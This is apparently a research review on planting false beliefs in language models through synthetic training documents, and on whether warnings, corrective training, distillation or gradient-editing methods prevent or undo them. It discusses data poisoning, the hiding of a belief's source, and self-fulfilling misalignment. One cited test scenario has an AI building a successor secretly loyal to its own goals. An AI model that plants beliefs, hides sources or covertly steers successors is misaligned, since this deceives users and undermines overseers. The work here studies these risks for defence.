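All the warnings described so far are separate from the sentences that make the claim. An editor could instead correct the claim where it appears, as in "bake at 450°F (this is wrong, use 350°F)", or deny it within the sentence, as in "never bake a cake at 450°F".

These should have different effects on training. A notice leaves the false sentence unchanged. So does a correction beside the claim, but it also trains the model to predict 350°F soon afterwards. A denial within the sentence means the model never trains on a plain assertion of the claim, though it still learns to predict 450°F after words about baking cakes. We might expect the denial to do the least harm, as long as the model takes the word "never" into account.

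No independent evidence shows which form of warning works best in training. Penman describes denials inserted into the text of Mayne and colleagues' documents, but tested only notices placed before and after each document. Slocum and colleagues compared warnings at two positions in a conversation, but both were notices.

The nearest result comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who corrected the false bushfire posts instead of labelling them. The corrections largely prevented the models from claiming arson arrests, but didn't reliably teach them how many people were charged over deliberately lit fires. The models gave a wrong number in 18 of 36 answers, compared with 17 of 36 for models trained on the false posts.

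Research on how models handle negation also gives some reason to doubt that a denial within the sentence would be enough. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding by Understanding Not* that pretrained models often handled negation incorrectly. They trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, with an added "unlikelihood" objective based on negated sentences. This objective penalises the model for giving certain words a high probability, and it reduced BERT's average error rate on a test of negated facts to 4%. The ordinary loss has no such penalty, and lowers the probability of other words only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

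Newer models can still represent a negated statement correctly and answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that a probe on the activations of two base models, which have not been trained as assistants, perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones. One model's answers reflected this distinction only weakly, and the other tended to rank false statements above true ones. Supervised finetuning corrected the answers of both. The wording of a negation can also matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not".

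These studies tested models on sentences in their prompts, so they don't show what a model learns from training on a denial. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) suggests how reading a denial might differ from training on one. It reports that some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, support the original answer when the prompt contains no negation and attend less to the words of that answer when it does. If rejecting a claim depends on a negating word in the prompt, a user's later question about oven temperatures, which lacks that word, wouldn't trigger the rejection.

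### Fiction and outdated facts in pretraining

Pretraining data includes many novels, satirical pieces and old news stories, yet models don't usually conclude that Hogwarts is a real school or that a president from the last century is still in office. This is an obvious objection to the idea that models ignore labels such as "a novel" during training, since we would expect much more confusion if they did.

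Some evidence suggests that the laboratory procedure itself confuses models about what is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested how well Qwen3-8B could tell 24 real entities from 24 fictional ones, and found that the model became much worse at this after training on false documents about a single fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls this problem "reality drift" and finds it in models that had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also tests a method that imitates training at an earlier stage by transplanting a planted belief between checkpoints (saved versions of a model). This avoided 68% to 78% of the drift on made-up entities. The confusion may therefore depend partly on when a model trains on the false documents, although neither experiment tested warnings.

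One reply is that models may learn that Hogwarts is fictional from other documents rather than from labels on the novels. Reviews, encyclopaedia articles and interviews with actors all discuss it as an invention. Similarly, later documents that name the new president contradict the outdated ones. In the planting experiments, however, no other documents discuss Sheeran's medal as a fabrication. If this reply is right, contradicting documents prevent the confusion, and the success of pretraining doesn't show that warnings work.

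Novels also have a distinctive style, whereas the false documents imitate news reports and textbooks. A model could use that style to distinguish a novel's events from facts, but some of what it learns from fiction still affects how it processes other text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares a BERT model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The second was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia text. This result is about language use rather than belief in facts, so it is only weak evidence against the objection.

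Chatbots sometimes repeat falsehoods from the web even when the source labels them as false. The researcher Thunström uploaded papers about bixonimania, an invented eye condition. According to Mind Matters, the papers stated that "this entire paper is made up" and thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

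This case may have little to do with training. Chatbots began repeating the claim within weeks of the upload, which is very soon for pretraining on new web pages to have an effect. They may have found the papers through live search, and perhaps used a passage that didn't include the disclaimer. A better test of the objection would add labelled false claims to pretraining data and vary whether other documents describe those claims as false.

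## Whether a later correction removes the false belief or only covers it

If a warning fails and a model learns to bake cakes at 450°F, its developers can still try to correct it afterwards. Suppose they do, and the model now answers 350°F. It could be in any of three states:

- The correction has erased the claim. The model behaves as it would if it had never trained on the false documents.
- The correction has outweighed the claim. The model gives 350°F and works with it, but 450°F remains a close rival that some pressure or further training could bring back.
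- The correction has silenced the claim. The model no longer says 450°F when someone asks, but still uses it when programming a smart oven.

A model gives the same answer to a direct question whether the correction silenced the false claim, outweighed it or erased it. Indirect tasks can expose a silenced claim. To distinguish an outweighed claim from an erased one, researchers use a relearning test, in which they train the corrected model and a copy that never saw the original false documents on a few of those documents. If the corrected model learns the claim faster than the copy, the correction had not fully erased it. Without the copy, fast learning proves little, because some false claims are easy to teach to any model.

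### Corrections in conversation

A correction in conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase a claim the model has learned and can at best override it until the conversation ends. Slocum and colleagues tried many such corrections, and those that only invited doubt had little effect on belief. Telling the models that recent finetuning had taught them something false lowered belief only slightly, and giving them more detail about the experiment lowered it a little further. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference.

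Asking a model to find the mistakes in a text that agreed with the planted claim substantially lowered its belief in egregious claims, but had much less effect on more plausible ones. One planted claim was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment in 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when in fact 59% voted against it. The researchers showed the trained model its own account of the vote and told it that a different model with false beliefs had written it. The model questioned only whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that was given the same story in its prompt, rather than in its training data, gave the real result.

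Models also maintained most false claims outside the egregious class after four turns of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet. The published debate about Kansas suggests one reason. The opponent questions how such a narrow win could have triggered a ban at once and whether the campaign's moderate message was sincere, but never mentions that voters rejected the amendment. The model answers with details from the invented story, such as high turnout in rural counties. The opponent is challenging the story's internal logic, which the universe context was written to make coherent. However, when the researchers presented outside facts that contradicted the models' claims, the models still found vague ways to reconcile the two.

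Supplying a full description of the world in which the planted claim was false worked much better. When a web search tool in a simulated task returned this description, the trained model's belief in the claim fell substantially. But when the search returned the false description, the original model, which had no planted claim, moved about as far towards the falsehood for most classes as the trained model had moved towards the truth. Models evidently follow search results whether or not they are true, so we can't conclude that the trained model had retained the true belief.

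The same description had less effect when a user presented it, though the effect was larger if the user sounded authoritative. It had the least effect in the system prompt. This somewhat supports the view that a text's source affects how much it influences a model, at least when the text is in context.

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar effect with their bushfire models. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. A search tool might therefore keep a poisoned model's answers mostly right, but only when it finds an accurate page.

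### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice contradictions. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in one such model, Qwen3-32B: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. They made it reason for longer in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps, telling it to think for a simulated working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. They also told it to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the methods consistently lowered belief in any of the three types of claim. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself.

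In each class, the model began its reasoning with one version of the claim and finished with the other in at most 10% of cases. When it switched, it usually moved from the false version to the true one on egregious claims, but from the true version to the false one on more plausible claims.

In one published example about cakes, the model's output mentions that 350°F is common advice but still settles on 450°F. Training on false documents had led the model to favor the false answer here without erasing the true one. This is consistent with the work of Churina and colleagues, who restored correct answers by patching.

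Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for criticising their firmly held beliefs. They think developers are likely to train future models to question their beliefs more, but add that the skill may not help enough in most tasks for training to strengthen it much.

### What probes can and can't show

Activations might reveal whether a model that asserts a planted claim still represents it as false. On Slocum and colleagues' ordinary truth probes, most planted claims outside the egregious class looked true, and the original facts looked false. But claims the researchers had only put in a prompt also passed this test, even though models mostly abandoned them under pressure. A good score on an ordinary probe therefore doesn't show that a belief is hard to correct.

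The stricter probe detected most of the planted claims. It missed every claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff.

The model may not actually disbelieve the claims that the probe caught, because a probe can use any difference that happens to accompany falsehood in its training data. To see what this one used, the researchers broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some of these features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, while others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or surprising.

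The false documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been partly responding to their tone. It caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff when the researchers left the planted truths out of its training data, presumably because it was responding to synthetic text. A model could represent "surprising but true" differently from "ordinary and true" and believe both.

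*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* looks for disbelief more directly, using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. The test counts words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" in the lens's output as the model answers. In Qwen3-8B, these words appeared when a model processed a false fact it had not trained on, but not when it processed its own planted claim. This is evidence against the idea that false-document training only teaches a model to say something it marks internally as false. The evidence is limited because a model could represent doubt in a form that doesn't translate into any of the chosen words.

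Both studies examined models that still held their planted claims. Using the same tools after a correction would help show whether 450°F still looks true inside a model that again outputs 350°F.

### Further training on the truth

The easiest way to change the weights is to continue training on clean text in the hope that the false claim fades. After planting false capitals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tian and Rizoiu trained it for another 2,048 steps on geography statements that left out the affected countries. The model then gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. In several other small models, clean text had little effect on false answers.

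A false claim can also seem to fade when only the exact figure has changed. As the bushfire models continued training, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 charges fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. The true figure was 24, and the researchers also checked whether the figure in each reply was above 50 and above 100. Many replies had only changed from 183 to 133, still above both thresholds, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Wrong results also rose in models trained on neutral text, so the false posts weren't the only cause. Even so, a developer who searched the replies for "183" would have concluded that the false claim was almost gone.

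Training on true statements worked much better, at least on direct questions. In one experiment, false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training data. After an equal amount of corrective training, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But in the earlier game with eight city cards, the corrected models reached the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. Models trained on true statements throughout reached it 88.4% of the time.

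The correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question, rather than just silencing the false claim. The corrected models showed little sign of a hidden belief in the planted capital, since their answers led to it on only 25 of 825 boards. They preferred "true" for 50.1% of the questions where it was correct and 49.0% of those where it wasn't, so their answers had become almost unrelated to the questions. Before the correction, the same models had found the true capital on 81% to 94% of boards, despite their false training.

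The result comes from three runs of one small model. In the other combinations of model and subject that the researchers followed to the end, some models with no false training also lost the ability to play after the same correction, so the false training may not have caused the loss there.

A second experiment, in which the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, gives better evidence that correction can outweigh a false claim without removing it. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, the same as models that had never seen the false statements. But the true capital's typical lead in score was only 4.5 to 5.1 in the corrected models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the others. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital in the game, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models that had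 never seen the false statements.

The corrected answers seem to survive unrelated training. Tian and Rizoiu corrected one Llama model and one Gemma model, then trained each on four times as much text that didn't mention the affected countries. Afterwards, neither model gave a planted answer on any of its 48 factual tests. This result comes from only one run per model.

Corrections could also lead a model to give misaligned answers. In experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, training models to say false things sometimes had this effect. They point out that a model can't distinguish an update that contradicts what it has learned from a false fact. Training a model on 350°F after it has thoroughly learned 450°F might therefore have the same effect, though they didn't test corrections of planted claims.

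### Bringing a suppressed answer back

None of the experiments on false capitals tested whether training the model on them again would revive the false belief. Researchers who study unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model, have tested this with other content. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a test from Deeb and Roger (2024), in which researchers finetune the edited model on paragraphs about the removed subject that leave out the answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions again, the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. With two unlearning methods applied to Gemma 2 2B, recovery levelled off within two passes through the paragraphs.

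Developers could run the same test on a planted claim. They could train a corrected model on documents from the false world that discuss bakery equipment but never give an oven temperature, then check whether the model goes back to saying 450°F.

How easily suppressed content returns depends on what the new training contains. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes editing a model to stop it from producing a memorised secret. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, depending on the edit, while the unedited model took two. Over 50 steps of training that didn't involve the secret, the secret's probability never exceeded 0.0026. However, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that erased logical rules can re-emerge after training on unrelated ones. It suggests that erasure often moves the weights only a short distance,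 so an almost random change can undo it.

Longer training may come closer to erasing a false belief that shorter training only suppresses. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network first learns artificial rules arranged in levels, then trains on data that exclude some of them. It soon stops using the excluded rules. For a while, it can still relearn those above the lowest level much faster than an untrained network can, but this advantage disappears after much more training. If planted claims behave the same way, a developer who stops training as soon as the model's answers look right will leave the false claim easy to restore.

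Most of these systems are small or artificial. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) recovers suppressed features in another small model and explicitly doesn't claim that unlearning works the same way in large language models.

A correction can also suppress too much. A model that avoids saying 450°F about anything, including pizza, is no closer to one that never saw the false documents. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a reference model retrained without the unwanted data. On TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, methods that make unwanted answers less likely ended at a distance of 0.7 to 1.2 from the reference, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier predictions. A correction that only penalises the false answer may therefore leave the model in a state that neither true nor false documents would have produced.

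### When only some of the false documents are known

Retraining without the false documents would be the surest way to erase a claim if developers could find them all. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) addresses the case where they can't. Earlier work on unlearning was largely about privacy, where the developer knows exactly which records to remove. With poisoned data, the developer may have identified only a small sample of the bad records, and retraining without that sample leaves the rest in the training data. Corrective unlearning tries to use the sample to correct the model's behaviour on the whole affected subject.

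*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) restates the problem using γ, the fraction of the harmful data that the developer has identified. The task gets harder as γ falls. There doesn't seem to be an established value of γ at which correction works for planted claims, but the repetition formula gives a rough idea of what simple deletion would need. With f false documents and t true ones, retraining without the identified documents gives

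p = (1 − γ)f / ((1 − γ)f + t)

For 300 false documents and 100 true ones, finding half of the false ones lowers p only from 0.75 to 0.60. In the experiments with different numbers of false documents, belief began to emerge at around 2,000, and 10,000 were enough to make the model believe most of the more plausible claims. Someone who found three quarters of a set of 40,000 would still leave 10,000, and would have to find 95% to leave only 2,000. A good corrective method would therefore have to generalise beyond the documents it is given.

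Another approach is to trace a bad output back to the poisoned training data that caused it, then retrain without that data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It can start from a single affected test example. It removed several kinds of poisoning and did better than the existing methods it was compared with. Applying it to a claim learned in pretraining would take a lot of compute, because it would mean repeating much of the pretraining.

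A less demanding approach is to unlearn the misinformation and then teach the correct facts. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tests this on models that handle both images and text. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, unlearning first made almost no difference to how well the model learned the correct facts. Its factuality score on them was 9.26 without unlearning and 9.19 to 9.23 with five unlearning methods. The score for the misinformation, which should be low, was 8.36 without unlearning and 7.87 to 8.49 with four of the methods, so in these cases the model learned the correct facts but largely kept the false ones. The fifth method lowered the misinformation score to 4.55.

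### Retracted information in people

People also continue to rely on information after a retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment described in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read that a waterworks shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that no evidence incriminated the company. They still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* reviews several explanations, including that a retraction without an alternative cause leaves a gap in the story, and that people can remember a claim without remembering that it was false. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* adds that the effect varies with how often the information appears, how credible the source is and when the correction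 comes. The effect isn't universal, and *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence that retracted allegations continue to affect people's impressions of others. Like these participants, the bushfire models could stop giving the false number and still repeat the story about arson. But the explanation based on memory assumes that a person can store a claim and its retraction separately and fail to connect them, whereas corrective training changes the same weights that hold the claim. Also unlike the participants, the corrected models that failed the capitals game seldom went back to the false claim and mostly chose some city other than the false capital.

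## Whether models can be trained to keep the warning with the claim

False documents with plain warnings contain no examples of how the model should answer when a user asks about the claim without mentioning the warning. Several researchers have tried to address this by training a model on the answers it would give right after reading the warning, or by altering the weight changes that false documents produce.

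### Copying the answers of a warned model

Models usually take a warning into account while it is in their prompt. Context distillation is meant to make that behaviour permanent. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes it as a general training method in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher answers questions with extra text in its prompt, such as instructions. The student gets the same questions without that text, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

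In one of their experiments, an 11-billion-parameter model was scored on ten language tasks by how much its answers overlapped with reference answers. It scored 43.4 with instructions in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation it scored 34.7 without the instructions, so distillation had moved most of the instructions' effect into the weights.

Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a student model can fail to learn a label. They taught a model to link four tasks to index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with its own kind of text, the model could work out the task from the text and ignore the number. When the prompt gave the wrong number, it still did the task that matched the text with 61% accuracy. Pairing every kind of text with every number reduced this to 16%. Training on false documents with warnings has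 the same weakness. If every article about cake temperatures has a warning and no other text does, the warning gives the model no information it couldn't get from the subject.

Penman used a version called in-context distillation as a baseline for Epistemic Goggles. Qwen3-8B trained on the false documents in the usual way, but with a second term in its loss:

L = L(documents) + β · KL(questions)

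KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it compares the student's answers to questions about the claim with those of a teacher whose prompt describes the content as fictional. The student can still learn to continue the article with 450°F, but answering a plain question with that figure now adds to its loss.

This worked well on the two subjects where Penman tried it. The models resisted the claim about Ed Sheeran's gold medal in 90% of answers and the one about the invented dentist in 100%. Weighting the second term at 0.5, 1 or 2 made little difference.

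The drawback is that every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman left out the 24 novelists and 50 other entities after estimating that they would take about 1,000 questions, but thought the method would quite likely have worked on them. A thousand questions is not many, since researchers in this field routinely generate 40,000 documents about a single claim, and a developer with a few known falsehoods could easily produce that many. The extra work would matter more for a large collection of unreliable text on thousands of subjects, because someone would first have to work out what each document claims.

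Distillation also takes computing time. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing it. If the teacher writes the training answers, the student learns quickly but trains on sentences it wouldn't write. If the student writes them, it ends up more accurate, but its answers soon drift into generic text that gives the teacher little to correct. In the paper's method, the student writes and the teacher takes over only at tokens where their predictions differ strongly. On three question-answering tasks, this nearly matched the accuracy of student-written answers with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. The method still needs questions for each subject, and the experiments taught models the contents of documents rather than scepticism towards them.

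Another way to save work is to train a separate network once and reuse it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains one to turn a new document into a LoRA, so that the model behaves as if the document were still in its prompt. In principle, a warning in the document should also keep its effect, but nobody seems to have tested this with false documents.

### How Epistemic Goggles changes training

Goggles is also a network that a developer trains once and reuses, but it works on the gradients during finetuning. The developer applies it only to documents known to be false and lets the model train normally on everything else. The false documents need no warnings.

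At each training step, the false documents produce an ordinary gradient, g, for the LoRA's two thin matrices. Goggles calculates a correction, r, and adds it before the optimiser, Adam, changes the weights:

new LoRA weights = Adam(old LoRA weights, g + r)

To calculate r, it uses three inputs for each token at each place where the LoRA is attached:

- the activation going in, which reflects what the model is processing
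- the gradient coming back from the output, which shows how ordinary training would change it
- the LoRA's current output, which shows what earlier steps have already changed.

Goggles turns these inputs into two short vectors and multiplies them to make a small edit for each token, then averages the edits over the document. The edits for each matrix can use only 32 learned directions, which keeps the network small. Before Goggles is trained, it produces a correction of zero, so the model learns exactly as it would without Goggles.

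Training Goggles involves one training process inside another:

1. A teacher, which is the original model with a prompt telling it to treat the planted content as fictional, answers questions about the false claim and questions on unrelated subjects.
2. In the inner loop, a LoRA trains for 20 steps on false documents about one subject, while Goggles edits each gradient.
3. The model with this LoRA answers the same questions without the teacher's instruction.
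4. In the outer loop, Penman's procedure measures how the two sets of answers differ and traces the difference back through some of the inner steps. This shows how the edits should have changed, and the procedure updates Goggles accordingly.
5. The process repeats for 700 outer steps, with many different subjects.

The outer loss adds two divergences, with equal weight:

L(Goggles) = KL(claim questions) + KL(unrelated questions)

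The claim questions push the model to treat the false content as the teacher does, and the unrelated questions penalise changes to everything else. Suppose the teacher, asked how hot an oven should be for a cake, gives 350°F a probability of 0.95 and 450°F a probability of 0.05. With the form of KL that Penman used, a student that gives 450°F a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 2.4. If it gives 450°F a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02. Goggles therefore learns to make edits that keep the probability of 450°F low, even though training on the documents still rewards the model for predicting 450°F.

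The length of the inner training runs was critical. Penman raised the maximum gradually from 20 steps to 300, because longer or faster-growing runs made the outer loop unstable. A Goggles trained only on 20-step runs failed in the long Sheeran test, where resistance fell to 15% and the model's general abilities collapsed. The final version worked for all 656 steps of that test, more than twice the length of its longest training run.

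### What the trained models did

Penman tested Goggles on the same four sets as ordinary training, but did not train it on any of them. With Goggles, the models treated the content as fictional in roughly 91% of answers, compared with about 9% after ordinary training on documents with warnings. If the 91% is a plain average of the four sets, as the 9% is, the rate for the novelists and the 50 entities must have been in the high nineties, because the other two sets had lower rates.

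The next table shows the share of answers that resisted the claim for those two subjects. Penman's appendix gives two figures for Goggles on each subject, evidently one for each version tested. The second version attaches a stated source to the documents instead of just treating them as fiction. The figures in the paper's text, main table and appendix differ slightly, so small gaps are not worth interpreting.

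| Method | Sheeran's medal | The dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no warnings | 22% | 30% |
| Ordinary training, with warnings | 22% | 0% |
| In-context distillation | 90% | 100% |
| Goggles, fictional | 90% | 76% |
| Goggles, stated source | 99% | 90% |

For the stated-source version, the teacher's prompt described each document as test content from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted to see whether a model would absorb false claims. Models trained through this Goggles mentioned that origin in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist claim, but in only 10% of those that rejected the claim about Sheeran's medal, where the questions were more mixed. They almost always mentioned it when a question was about whether the content was real, and never on neutral questions late in training.

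Models trained through Goggles keep a warning with the claim and mention it where it is relevant. In the reliability-tag experiments, by contrast, a probe could not detect which tag a claim had come with. But the models trained through Goggles didn't learn the warning from the documents, which contained none. Goggles attaches only the label it was trained to attach, so a different label requires training a new Goggles.

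Goggles did little damage to the models' other knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stayed within the margin of error. Penman also checked real facts connected with the invented subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers drifted by 0.007 with the fictional version, compared with 0.003 after ordinary training. They drifted by 0.033 with the stated-source version, entirely on questions about whether something was real. Labeling a document as fake can evidently make a model slightly more likely to treat the real things in it as fake too.

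The paper also reports that the effect persists when the model trains further on material that pushes it back towards the claim, whereas the effects of earlier methods wear off. If this result holds up, further training doesn't always move a model back towards believing the claim, and the hard part is getting it to treat the documents as false in the first place.

### How far to trust the result

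Penman is the paper's only author, and there seems to be no independent replication. All the tests used LoRA on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether Goggles would work in pretraining, with full finetuning or on a larger model. The margins of error come from repeating the tests with the documents in different orders but the same trained Goggles, so they don't include variation from training Goggles again. The base model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers about the novelists and the 50 entities.

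Penman also warns that the effect of Goggles doesn't appear if the model trains at a lower learning rate than the one used to train Goggles. But Goggles still worked in the long Sheeran and dentist runs, which used a tenth of that rate. Those runs had 656 steps instead of 20, so the total amount of training may matter more than the learning rate.

We also can't be sure what the models learned. Penman found that Goggles made the LoRA's changes to the weights unusually strong, with about 99% of their energy in a single direction. Limiting their strength didn't reduce resistance. Goggles may add a powerful general signal for "this is fiction" and leave the details of the claim mostly unchanged. The main tests use five questions per claim, and their scoring catches some indirect belief, such as counting the supposed winner among the medallists, but they don't ask a model to use the claim in a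 practical task such as programming a smart oven.

### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a method called "model immunization", which needs no extra network. They train a model on a small number of falsehoods, each labelled as false and paired with its correction. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had rejected, and added 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the falsehoods made up 5% of the examples. They used this mix to train four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

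On average, the share of 200 unseen false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Their score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, while their score on MMLU fell by only half a point. The researchers varied the dose for one model, Mistral 7B:

| Share of labelled falsehoods | False claims rejected | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4 |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2 |
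| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1 |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2 |

Some of the benefit carried over to new subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics.

These figures don't measure how often the models rejected true claims. A model that called everything false would reject 100% of the test claims, and it would do well on TruthfulQA too, where "no" is often the right answer. Raza and colleagues list over-refusal among the problems still to study, and describe their argument as "primarily conceptual". They also compare the trained models with the original ones, not with models trained only on the ordinary questions. Rejection rose with the dose of labelled falsehoods, though, so they probably account for much of the change.

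It is unclear whether this helps with false documents. In Raza and colleagues' data, the false claim comes first and the model learns to respond with the correction, so the loss rewards rejecting the claim. When a document carries a notice, the loss still rewards predicting the false text itself. The question-and-answer format alone doesn't stop models from learning false claims. When Slocum and colleagues put warnings in invented conversations, the models still learned the more plausible claims, presumably because the assistant's replies went on to assert them.

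The claims also differ, because fact-checkers had already debunked the ones in the immunization data, and some of those debunkings were probably in the models' pretraining data. The training may therefore have taught the models to express doubts that their pretraining data already supported. The comparison with vaccines suggests that an immunized model should also resist false documents it is trained on later, but Raza and colleagues didn't test this. One test would be to immunize a model and then train it on the 40,000 cake documents.

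### A tag that marks claims as true

Models can also learn a label with the opposite meaning, one that marks claims as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes teaching a model to believe whatever appears in a "facts" tag, so that researchers don't have to train a new model for every false claim. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tagged documents about many false facts, then filled the tag with facts it had not been trained on and asked it questions.

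The belief rate here is stricter than usual because it counts an answer only if the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

Adding documents about the same facts helped much less. With 40 training facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate for unseen facts in the tag from 0.21 to 0.32. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for one document, but that is the original model's score.) A model evidently has to be trained on many different claims with a label to learn what the label means.

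It also needs examples without the label. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the tag's effect also appeared in answers without a tag, at rates of 0.56 to 0.77 depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.10 for ordinary false-document training. They therefore added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, all answered by the original model. They also put some true facts in tags, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

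For most types of claim, the resulting model used a tagged fact in causal questions and Fermi estimates nearly as often as a model trained on that fact alone. It did worse on events after the knowledge cutoff, and it cited the tag more often in practical tasks. After a user told it twice that it was wrong, it held to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Ordinary training on false documents produced firmer beliefs than this.

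The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the belief rate after two challenges to 55%. But the belief rate measures the same behaviour that was rewarded, so the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. Someone who wanted a model to remember a warning would instead reward it for naming the source.

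A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, kept better track of the source. It acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but acted on it without citing the tag at most 20% of the time. This is a failure for researchers who want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, but mildly encouraging for warnings. However, the tag was in the prompt when the model answered, so the model didn't have to remember it from training.

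Training with the tag also did less harm than ordinary false-document training to the model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. The researchers scored this ability as the average probability of "real" for real entities minus that for fictional ones. When the fictional entities were newly invented, such as the mineral "orrenite", the original model scored 0.938. Models trained on documents about a single false fact scored 0.620 on average, and the tag-trained model scored 0.842. Scores fell only because the models became more likely to accept invented entities as real. Ordinary false-document training raised the average probability that an invented entity was real from 0.008 to 0.343, while training with tags raised it to 0.116. Because the false fact is already in the prompt, the model may be able to predict the document with less change to its general idea of what exists.

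### Practice at using a label

All these methods train the model on what follows from a label, whereas a plain warning only shows it the label. The distillation questions penalize the model for repeating the claim once the warning is gone, and Goggles learns from the same kind of comparison. Immunization rewards the model for giving the correction. The facts tag comes before documents whose content depends on it, and the training also includes examples of how to answer when the tag is absent.

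Models seem to need training on many different claims to learn to keep the warning with the claim. The facts tag worked much better with thousands of facts than with a hundred, the reliability tags each covered about 1,000 people, and immunization used 1,611 claims. A developer who puts a new kind of notice on documents about a single subject gives the model almost none of this training, however many documents there are.

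None of these experiments shows that a model can learn to respect ordinary written warnings on new documents. Goggles and in-context distillation worked on documents without warnings, immunization used short claims, and the facts tag had to be in the prompt when the model answered. A direct test would train a model on false documents about a thousand subjects, each with a written warning at the top, and on true documents about a thousand other subjects, without warnings. The model would also train on questions that never mention the warnings, with answers that reject the false claims and accept the true ones. It would then train on the cake documents with only the same warning at the top, and the researchers would ask it how hot the oven should be.

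## Whether counter-examples and prohibitions work for behaviour as well as facts

Training data also contains a lot of text about AI systems, including safety research, news stories and novels in which a computer turns on its makers. A chat assistant is a model continuing a conversation in which one speaker is an AI, so what it has learned about AIs can affect how it behaves. If much of that text shows AIs deceiving people, the assistant may become more likely to deceive people too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

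A developer can counter bad behaviour much as they would false facts, by adding documents in which AIs behave well or by labelling the bad conduct as forbidden. But a report of an AI deceiving its testers may be true. In that case, a warning that the document is false would not help, because the developer wants the model to believe the report without copying the conduct.

### Adding documents about good and bad conduct

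In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

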